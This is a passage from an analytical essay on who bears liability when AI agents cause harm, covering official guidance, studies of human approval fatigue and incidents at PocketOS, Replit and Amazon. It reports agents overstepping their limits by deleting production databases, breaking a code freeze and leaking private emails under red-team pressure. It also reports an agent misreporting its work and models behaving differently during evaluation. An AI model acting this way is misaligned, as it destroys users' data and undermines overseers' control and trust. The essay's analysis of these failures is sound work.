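Backups are the cheapest protection against lost files, provided the agent can't reach them. A folder that syncs to the cloud isn't enough, because it may sync the deletion too. The architects in Ghent would have needed a second copy of their drawings under a login the agent didn't have, and they should have tested it by restoring a few files. With a nightly backup, they would have lost at most a day's work instead of drawings worth €100,000. Backups can't reverse a payment or recall a leaked file, so a firm that handles other people's secrets needs other safeguards too.

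Logs can prevent repeated mistakes, because someone may notice the pattern, but they don't prevent the first one. They also help to settle who was at fault. An agent that can edit its own log might erase the evidence. The six agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed the request. They admit that agents' logs can be huge and repetitive. A small business can't read everything in them, but it could check every payment and deletion once a week.

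The law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises organisations to build defensible records of how they reduced risk. This advice is useful, but a log full of warnings that nobody acted on helps the claimant more than the company.

Somebody must also be able to stop the agent. New Business, a British business site, published advice that an organisation should decide who can do this before it connects the agent to real systems or data, and should give those people the authority and an incentive to intervene. Without that incentive, a junior employee who would get in trouble for halting the month's invoices may wait for her manager while the agent keeps sending them.

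People may still react too slowly, so IMDA also suggests halting an agent automatically when it tries to gain unauthorised access. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also cause problems, for example if it has moved only half of a customer database to a new system. The business then needs someone who knows how to finish or reverse the job by hand.

### Testing before wider access

A user can test an agent on invented orders before letting it touch real accounts. IMDA advises organisations to test whether an agent completes its tasks, follows company policy and uses its tools correctly. They should repeat the tests, because the same agent may pass once and fail the next time. They should also test how it copes with errors and unusual cases. A test for the Leeds shop might include an email with hidden payment instructions.

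Passing a test is limited evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent handles 300 test messages without a mistake, its true error rate is probably below 1% by the usual statistical rule, assuming the test messages resemble real ones. But an agent with an error rate just under 1% would still make almost 30 mistakes a month if it handled 3,000 real messages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that models may behave differently during evaluation.

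Official advice therefore combines testing with gradual access. A company can begin with experienced staff, a few trusted tools or a system where mistakes do little harm. The Leeds agent might spend its first month drafting refunds for the owner to send. If the drafts were good, it could pay refunds under £50 by itself. After changing the model or adding a connection, the owner should repeat at least some of the tests, because the old results may no longer apply.

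### What the official guidance says

The guidance from CISA and its partners is the most technical and most cautious of the three documents. It makes dozens of recommendations, covering both companies that build agents and organisations that run them. Only a large security team could follow some of these, such as having agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. The agencies wrote the guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry, so a court is unlikely to expect a furniture shop to follow all of it. But the list is so long that a claimant's lawyer will nearly always find something on it that the defendant didn't do.

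In Singapore's framework, IMDA divides the people who use agents into two groups. Customers who deal with a company's agent should know that it is an agent, what it may do, how the company uses their data and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Employees who use agents in their own work also need training, including in how agents commonly fail. They should follow the company's policies and report faults promptly.

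Under the framework, a company might also tell customers to double-check everything the agent says. This would probably give the company little protection, since the Munich court gave little weight to a similar argument from Google. The part on employees is better because it requires the organisation to prepare them before holding them responsible. The framework also states plainly that continuous human oversight of every task becomes impractical at scale.

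The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November by Britain's financial regulator, covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the agent. The firm must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls will manage those risks in real time and under stress, which it could not do if it knew only what the supplier's marketing material said.

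Banks must also prepare for their customers' agents. The FCA expects a firm to work out how it will recognise such an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The firm should consider whether to accept payment instructions from an agent, and what liabilities it would take on if it did.

On 30 November the FCA outlined good and poor practice and called for clear limits on agents (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

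| | CISA and allies, in the Australian Signals Directorate document | IMDA, Singapore | FCA, United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Organisations that deploy agents | Financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Explains how binding rules apply |
| Suitable tasks | Low-risk and non-sensitive ones | Those where the organisation can tolerate the remaining risk | Regulated activities too, with authorisation |
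| Access | The minimum for the task, with credentials that expire | The minimum for the task, and no more than the user has | Customers should understand how much authority they delegate |
| Human approval | High-impact actions | High-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions | Firms must establish how customers authorise transactions |
| Once the agent is running | Continuous monitoring and protected logs | Gradual rollout, alerts and audits of human oversight | Controls that work in real time and under stress |
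| People using the agent | Better AI literacy across the organisation | Information for customers and training for staff | Separate guidance for consumers |

The documents largely agree on supervision but differ on which jobs an agent should do. The May guidance limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, whereas the FCA accepts that some will move money and arrange loans. In July, even the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) sounded less strict, advising organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". If a bank were sued, a court would probably give most weight to guidance from the bank's own regulator. An organisation without sector-specific guidance has more reason to worry that a claimant will quote the stricter limit in the May guidance.

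### From a hobbyist to a hospital

The cost test shows roughly how the duty grows with the amount at risk. If safeguards cut the yearly chance of a loss from 1% to 0.1%, they are worth up to 0.9% of the amount at risk each year. That is €18 for the hobbyist, €1,800 for the joinery business, and €45,000 for a hospital that could cause €5 million of harm. In practice the odds would also differ between users, but probably much less than the amount at risk.

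A private person can't buy monitoring software for €18, but he can keep approval prompts on for payments and deletions, give the agent a prepaid card with €100 on it, and keep a copy of the family photos on an unplugged drive. The FCA's consumer guidance suggests similarly modest steps. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), consumers can approve each transaction or let the agent work within limits set in advance. The regulator also encourages them to find out what protection they have if a transaction goes wrong, and to think about what personal information they disclose. Checking the protection matters because a bank may treat a payment as authorised if the customer gave the agent the means to make it.

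A private person owes much more care when an AI agent handles other people's property. A sailing club's treasurer can't defend himself by saying he took as much care with the club's roof fund as he does with his own pocket money. If he isn't willing to set up proper controls, he can easily avoid connecting the agent to the club's account.

A small firm should do more. It could give the agent its own login, cap its payments, keep backups out of its reach and name somebody who can stop it. It should also tell staff what the agent may do and write down, even on a single page, which risks it considered. Being small or new to the technology is a weak excuse. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced one, because a driver's inexperience doesn't make the injury any less serious for the person hurt. A shop with no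 technical staff needn't understand cryptography, but if it can't work out what its agent has access to, it should pay for an hour of help or give the agent less to do.

Banks would find it much harder to plead ignorance, because they employ specialists and their regulator has told them what it expects. The FCA's Mills Review doesn't currently recommend a separate AI regime for retail financial services, according to Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review*, but existing rules on customers' interests, senior managers and operational resilience apply. One of these, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. A bank that let an agent move customers' savings would need independent monitoring and a tested plan in case the agent failed, and a clause in its supplier's contract wouldn't replace either.

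In a hospital, a small administrative error can injure someone. Suppose an agent that rebooks outpatient appointments delays a biopsy by three months because the patient didn't answer a text message. The useful precautions are to block the agent from urgent referrals and have a clerk approve any long delay. A spending cap or backup wouldn't help, and any cancer might spread before someone read the log. The hospital also needs staff who can still schedule appointments by hand. Singapore's updated framework warns that people lose such skills once agents take over entry-level work. If the hospital can't spare a clerk, it should limit the agent to appointments that can safely wait.

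## Whether users understand the risks and keep safeguards on

A hospital clerk who approves long delays protects patients only if she reads what she approves. Much of the advice on running agents depends on someone checking like this hour after hour. If a reasonably careful person can't keep that up, a user who misses something hasn't necessarily been careless, and a maker that knows this can hardly treat the user's approval as an adequate safeguard.

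In *The T.J. Hooper*, common practice did not excuse tug owners for failing to carry radios, which they could easily have bought. But most people may be unable to stay alert through 300 nearly identical requests, and if ordinary users can't meet a duty, that is a good reason to put more of the burden on makers.

### How often people approve

The largest body of data comes from Anthropic, which can see how customers use its programming agent, Claude Code. In its manual mode, the agent asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

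A high approval rate does not by itself show whether a user reviews requests carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them would do damage. A perfect reviewer would approve 980, the same number as someone who rejects 20 at random and probably stops none of the dangerous ones. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to plant a request known to be dangerous and see whether the reviewer rejects it.

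When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a user may reject a safe plan if she wants the job done another way.

People also give the agent more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

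Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise their agents, but now do so by watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting give little evidence that users were watching for danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic also has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells agents that are worth more when they can work alone, and it uses the findings to argue against laws that would require approval of every action.

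Some users remove the checks altogether. Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. It also reported that 62% of users had either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

The evidence is more encouraging for businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Anthropic examined 998,481 actions and found that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. But Claude classified the actions, and it sometimes wrongly classified them as involving a human. The sample also counts actions rather than organisations, so one busy customer can outweigh hundreds of small firms, and the 80% figure doesn't show how many organisations have proper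 controls.

### What developers say they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions and 53% said they restricted what the agent could reach, but only 20% said they logged or audited its actions. Respondents described their own habits, and the researchers recruited them through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so the figures don't represent organisations or developers in general.

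Nearly two-thirds of users (64%) often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, and 21% often did so when the agent wanted to read passwords or other sensitive files. Among people who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Users can check code again later, but by then a command they approved may already have deleted something.

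Ignorance of the risks doesn't seem to be the main problem. About three-quarters of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of those who did, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about accidents seems unlikely to make people careless. Perhaps people who approve actions freely see more accidents of their own. Either way, the survey gives makers little reason to expect a warning to be enough. Warnings do affect some people, though. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recalled becoming more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

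### Do supervisors notice mistakes?

In the largest experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

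These testers risked less than people working on their own files, and Anthropic published the result to support a product that replaces manual approval. Still, only a very large correction would make 13.6% respectable.

Smaller academic studies, which mostly tested whether people notice wrong answers or faulty code, also found poor supervision. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic tests didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions, but participants still missed the fault in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

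Advanced programmers caught 57% of these faults and beginners 17%, although one group had only six people and the other seven. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Time seemed to matter, since people spent nearly 11 minutes on the tasks where they found the fault and under six where they didn't.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. The second sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, but a person whose attention lapses after one success would be poorly suited to supervising an agent that usually succeeds.

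An agent's account of its work can also mislead people. In Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues' *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. One asked it to order a pizza. The agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in the basket, and the participant believed this, but there were only two. On a harder task, comparing the cost of annual aquarium passes with day tickets for a family, person and agent together got the answer wrong in ten of twelve attempts.

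Attention may also fade over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied people who review proposed changes to open-source software. As the same reviewers saw more changes written by agents, their approval rate for those changes rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and they put less effort into comments, while their approval rate for human-written changes fell. The agents may have improved, but that would not obviously explain why reviewers wrote less about the changes.

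Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested web pages designed to trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the trick when they supervised an agent than when they didn't. But they also paid less attention to anything on the page outside the agent's chosen path, which exposed them to different tricks.

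### People who don't write software

Most of this evidence comes from programmers, who should be better than average at judging what a command does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 Americans who work outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

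One group approved or refused each action. For another group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The last group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
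| The user, every time | 34 | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| An AI model, then the user | 44 | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Participants in all groups felt well in control.

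The AI model identified all seven unrequested actions and showed each one to the user, but users approved them 46% of the time, so identifying the actions wasn't enough to prevent them. But "unrequested" doesn't always mean unwanted. In the group that decided everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have thought it a good idea. Only 7 of 34 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The simulation also involved no real money, and Yan assigned some later recruits to the rules group without randomising.

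### *Agents of Chaos*

These studies mostly gave an agent one supervisor and a tidy task. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up a messier test in February 2026. They ran agents with the open-source software OpenClaw and gave them email accounts, a chat service, persistent memory, file storage and free use of the command line. Each agent had an owner and ran on its own isolated virtual machine. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

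They often succeeded. One researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but after the researcher kept pressing and twice approved a drastic solution, it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, and Ash's owner had to reinstall everything. Ash also gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, because he claimed to be in a hurry.

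An agent called Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but when asked for the full emails, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details. In another case, an outsider got an agent to store a link to rules that the outsider could edit at any time. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without anyone telling it to.

The agents also resisted some attacks, including a request to help forge an email. Shapira and colleagues did not try to measure how often each failure happens, and their study couldn't have done so, because the participants were trying to cause trouble, the software was at an early stage, and the owners had imposed no limits on tools. A study like this can show that a failure is possible in realistic conditions. That matters for foreseeability, because anyone who connected such an agent to a client's mailbox after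 February 2026 had public evidence that a stranger might get it to hand over the contents.

The researchers suggest several parties who might be at fault for the wiped email: the person who asked for the deletion, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, OpenClaw's developers and the company that trained the model. They conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they observed what agents did, and no court or insurer tried to divide the loss. A judge could well start with the person who kept pressing for the deletion.

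The researchers' trouble setting up the agents may be more relevant to ordinary users. They had to install missing software by hand and often used other coding agents to repair the configuration. Ash lacked a delete function because its setup was incomplete. If AI researchers find this hard, a florist who installs OpenClaw is unlikely to get it right. She could limit whose messages the agent acts on, but no amount of care would make the model immune to prompt injection.

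Some owners also leave the agent's control page reachable by strangers. At the end of January 2026, the security company Censys counted more than 21,000 OpenClaw installations visible from the open internet. Censys sells this kind of scan data, so it benefits from alarming figures. A visible page may still require a password, and some of the machines were probably abandoned experiments. The count roughly shows how many installations an attacker could find, but not how many the attacker could get into or whether the owners knew they were exposed.

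### Careless users or an impossible job?

If carelessness were the whole explanation, people would click through the third prompt about as readily as the sixtieth, however the prompts were worded, and the remedy would be training or the threat of liability. If the product requires too much attention, the same people should do better with fewer decisions and clearer information.

Anthropic's testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% later, which suggests fatigue. But fatigue can't explain why they missed so many at the start. In Yan's experiment, people who saw ten prompts blocked no more than people who saw 18, though the groups also differed in other ways. Neither number of prompts is large enough to exhaust anyone.

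Users may fail to understand the risks partly because many permission prompts are nearly impossible to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative format. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review, or lack of it, played a part in 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One prompt asked permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but executes whatever code is in that file, and the prompt didn't show the code. Because the reports came from people with complaints, they can't show how common these problems are.

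Developers ask for something more concrete to check. In Wu and colleagues' survey, respondents who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the agent's changes were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review. The comparison may help, or careful people may just be more likely to use it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned an agent's display to spell out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. In an experiment, twelve people found errors faster with the new display, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends organising the display around the user's expectations for the whole task, so that users don't have to judge one action at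 a time. That sounds sensible and fits with people's greater willingness to reject plans, but it needs the same kind of test.

An experiment could settle the argument by having people work on their own projects and planting the same harmless imitation of a dangerous command in each one. It would vary only how many prompts people saw beforehand and how clearly each prompt explained what approving it would do. It could also offer some people a bonus for catching the command. If the bonus helped people catch it much more than clearer prompts did, users would deserve more of the blame.

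Even without that experiment, makers can't claim they didn't foresee the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attackers who deliberately wear reviewers down.

Users still make some decisions that don't require constant attention. Someone who turns off every prompt on a computer that holds a client's records makes a single choice, usually with time to think. It is much fairer to blame her for that than for missing the one bad command in an afternoon of good ones. Passi and Singh (2026) draw a similar division in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, they think a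 supervisor needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, be able to control it and have time to intervene. A user can learn what the system can do, but the other three depend heavily on the product's design and how much time her employer allows.

### What a safer default achieved

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced manual approval with "auto mode" as the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In auto mode, a separate AI check examines the agent's riskier actions. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

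The check was given the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers and blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six of the commands it allowed, so 110, about one in ten, got past both. The check's performance did not fall as sessions grew longer.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. With the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so most of the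 protection came from the models.

The check does less well when an agent goes too far in trying to help. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In these misses, it often identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

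These results make it harder to defend a product that relies on the user's approval alone, at least for programming, where a maker has shown that an automatic check is practical. They are weaker evidence about an agent that pays refunds for a small shop, because another AI model can often recognise a dangerous shell command but may not be able to tell a £475 refund to the wrong account from any other refund unless it can see the customer's payment history.

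Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. After its own experiment, a company that follows this advice shouldn't assign this review to someone who has already clicked through 50 prompts that day. It could leave the automatic check on and save human review for a few changes.

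## How misuse was told from defect in real incidents

When a dangerous command gets past both the automatic checks and a tired reviewer, whether the user or the maker should pay for the damage depends on facts that the two often describe differently. Four well-known incidents show how far public evidence can resolve these disputes.

### Six questions

No statute sets out a test for telling misuse from defect when an AI agent causes harm. But the existing rules on purpose, defects, carelessness and shared fault suggest six questions, which are easiest to answer in this order:

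1. Was the task within the product's stated purpose?
2. Which safeguard was missing, and was it off by default or did the user turn it off?
3. Would that safeguard have prevented the harm?
4. Did the agent exceed its instructions or its permissions?
5. Could the maker have foreseen the lapse and prevented it cheaply?
6. Did another supplier contribute?

The first question is whether the agent was used for its intended purpose, because the answer can settle the matter, as it probably would for the refund agent wired to a gas kiln. If the task was an ordinary one, the next question is whether the safeguards were on and working. Turning one off counts against the user, while leaving it off by default, or never building it, counts against the maker. If the safeguard was on and didn't work, the product was probably defective. A missing or failed safeguard matters only if it would have made a difference,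 and backups, for example, wouldn't have stopped the Leeds theft.

If an agent gets past a permission setting, there is a fault in whatever was supposed to enforce that setting. Blame is harder to assign when an agent ignores an instruction but stays within its permissions. The model has failed, but the user may also have relied on a written instruction when a permission setting would have been safer.

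Other suppliers are easy to overlook. Agents often cause damage through a service that neither the user nor the agent maker runs, such as a bank or a cloud host, and the cheapest precaution may be for that service to add a delay or require confirmation.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, PocketOS was using an agent for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was part of the programming tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of what is known about the agent's actions comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, published the next day.

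The agent found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It took a token, which works like a password, from a file unrelated to its task and used it to send Railway a single command. The command took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production database, the live data that customers relied on.

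Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. By Crane's account, Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". On Saturday morning, people who came to collect rental cars found that the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

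Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered, and Cooper later said that the recovery had taken 30 minutes once the two men were in touch, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The data came back "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). By then millions of people had seen Crane's post, and most small businesses can't count on that kind of attention when they need to recover data.

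### What PocketOS and Railway said

Crane and Railway disagree most about the token, which PocketOS had created to add and remove web addresses for its services. Crane says that nothing warned PocketOS that the token could also delete a volume, and that every Railway token could in effect do anything. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explaining that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, but that this token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token more access than the job needed.

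Both accounts can be true. A narrower token might not have helped, because managing live web addresses would probably have required access to the live project. Abdelwahab describes tokens limited by location, such as a project, but not by action, such as deleting. If that description is complete, even the narrowest suitable token could have been used to delete the production database.

They also disagree about the backups. Railway let customers schedule daily, weekly or monthly backups, and kept the monthly ones for 89 days, according to Railway's *Backups* as it stood in February. A customer might reasonably assume that these copies would survive if the original were lost. But Crane found a line in Railway's documentation warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab replied that the command had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also kept separate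 disaster copies offsite. Railway has since told customers on its support forum, in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, that it is separating backups from volumes so that deleting a volume can't also delete its backups. That suggests Crane's complaint was largely right.

After the incident, Railway also gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion sent by software. These deletions had previously taken effect immediately, while deletions made through Railway's website already had the 48-hour delay. Cooper still described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions.

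### The missing fact about Cursor

Cursor's part in the deletion is the hardest to judge because nobody has said publicly which approval setting was on. Crane lists the model, the safety rules and the marketing claims that PocketOS had relied on, but he doesn't mention the setting. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

Cursor's documentation from 10 May, sixteen days after the deletion, shows why the setting matters. According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, commands needed the user's approval by default and agents couldn't send arbitrary requests over the network. Cursor's *Terminal* described a slightly different default, in which commands ran automatically but inside a sandbox with no network access. Even if a user turned network access on, the default list of permitted sites didn't include Railway's. Under either default, Cursor should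 have blocked the command to Railway or asked the user to approve it. The sandbox wouldn't have stopped the agent from reading the token, because it let agents read files all over the computer.

Someone at PocketOS may have approved the command without understanding it. Someone may earlier have chosen "Run Everything", a mode that Cursor told users never to use, or told Cursor to run commands of this type without asking. Or the protections may have been on and failed, or may have been weaker in April than in May. Cursor would bear much more of the blame in the last two cases.

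By late June, Cursor had made Auto-review its default mode, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to the company's documentation. In this mode, another AI model reviews commands that are neither pre-approved nor confined to the sandbox. Cursor has not publicly linked the change to PocketOS.

### Applying the test to PocketOS

The task was well within Cursor's purpose, since programmers buy it for this kind of routine work. Several safeguards were missing. Railway did not delay deletions made by software, and PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Keeping the token elsewhere would probably have prevented the deletion. A delay would have made it reversible, and a nightly backup held by another company would have limited the loss to a day's bookings.

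The agent exceeded its instructions in the ordinary sense, because nobody had asked it to delete anything. Whether it broke a specific rule is less clear. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against destructive "git commands" that the user hadn't requested. Git tracks changes to code, and the agent had instead deleted a volume at Railway, a cloud host. A lawyer for Cursor could argue that the rule didn't cover this, though any programmer would understand that it was meant to prevent unrequested destruction. The agent did stay within its permissions at Railway.

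There is good evidence that Railway could have foreseen the problem. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deletion by software was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletion through the website. Railway therefore knew about the difference and had already built the remedy for one of the two routes. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the customer johanstivenrengifo reported that Railway's own built-in agent had deleted a production database's volume when asked only to look into a connection error. This account carries less weight because it is unconfirmed and its date is uncertain.

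Railway's later changes would help PocketOS less in court than they might seem to. American federal courts don't let a claimant use a repair made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective or careless, because allowing this might discourage companies from making repairs. A claimant can use the repair to show that a fix was feasible if the company denies that it was. The delay on the website is better evidence because it was there before the incident.

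On the public evidence, Railway and PocketOS share the blame. Railway serves AI agents, so it should have expected one to send a foolish command. PocketOS should have kept its own copy of its customers' records because their businesses depend on it. Cursor's share of the blame depends on the setting.

### Replit's single database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an application with Replit's agent. Replit sells to people who want to make software by describing it, which is often called vibe coding, and many of them can't program. The agent deleted a database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, and had repeated it eleven times in capital letters.

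Lemkin was using Replit for a task it advertised. Replit gave each application a single database for both development and live use, so there was no separation for Lemkin to turn off. Separate databases, which professional programmers had used for decades, would have prevented the loss. SaaStr asks whether the mix-up was "our fault" and answers that it never imagined the development and live databases would be the same. That seems a fair answer, since Replit had promised Lemkin he wouldn't need a developer.

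Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, didn't blame Lemkin. He called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible", in a post quoted in Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Replit offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the company also announced a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them, and began testing separate databases that month. Replit's *Development and production* says an agent's changes to the development database no longer directly modify the live data.

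Of the four incidents, this one looks most like a defect, because Lemkin had no setting that would have enforced the freeze. But by SaaStr's own account the agent had broken the freeze more than once, so he had reason to doubt that it would follow an instruction. He could have exported a copy of the data or stopped work, and a court might reduce his claim because he did neither.

### Amazon and its own agent

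In December 2025, Amazon's AI agent Kiro deleted a production environment. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system used by Amazon's customers, and that it had chosen to delete the environment and rebuild it. The interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the newspaper's sources, the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that was normally required.

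Amazon disputed the report in a public statement. It blamed the interruption on user error, specifically a misconfigured access role, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It stressed that the event affected only one region and one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon said Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

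Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which explains why the agent was able to delete the environment but not why it decided to do so when asked to change a system. Narrower access would probably have prevented the deletion. But an engineer with the same excessive access would rarely have made that choice, so the access and the agent's judgement may both have been at fault.

Amazon was also the maker, the user and the host, so blaming the user didn't move any cost to another company, though it did protect the reputation of a product that Amazon sells. The explanation could still be true, and official guidance lists excessive access as one of the most common mistakes in running agents. But no outside investigator has published the role's settings, the instructions the engineer gave or the plan that Kiro followed.

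### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

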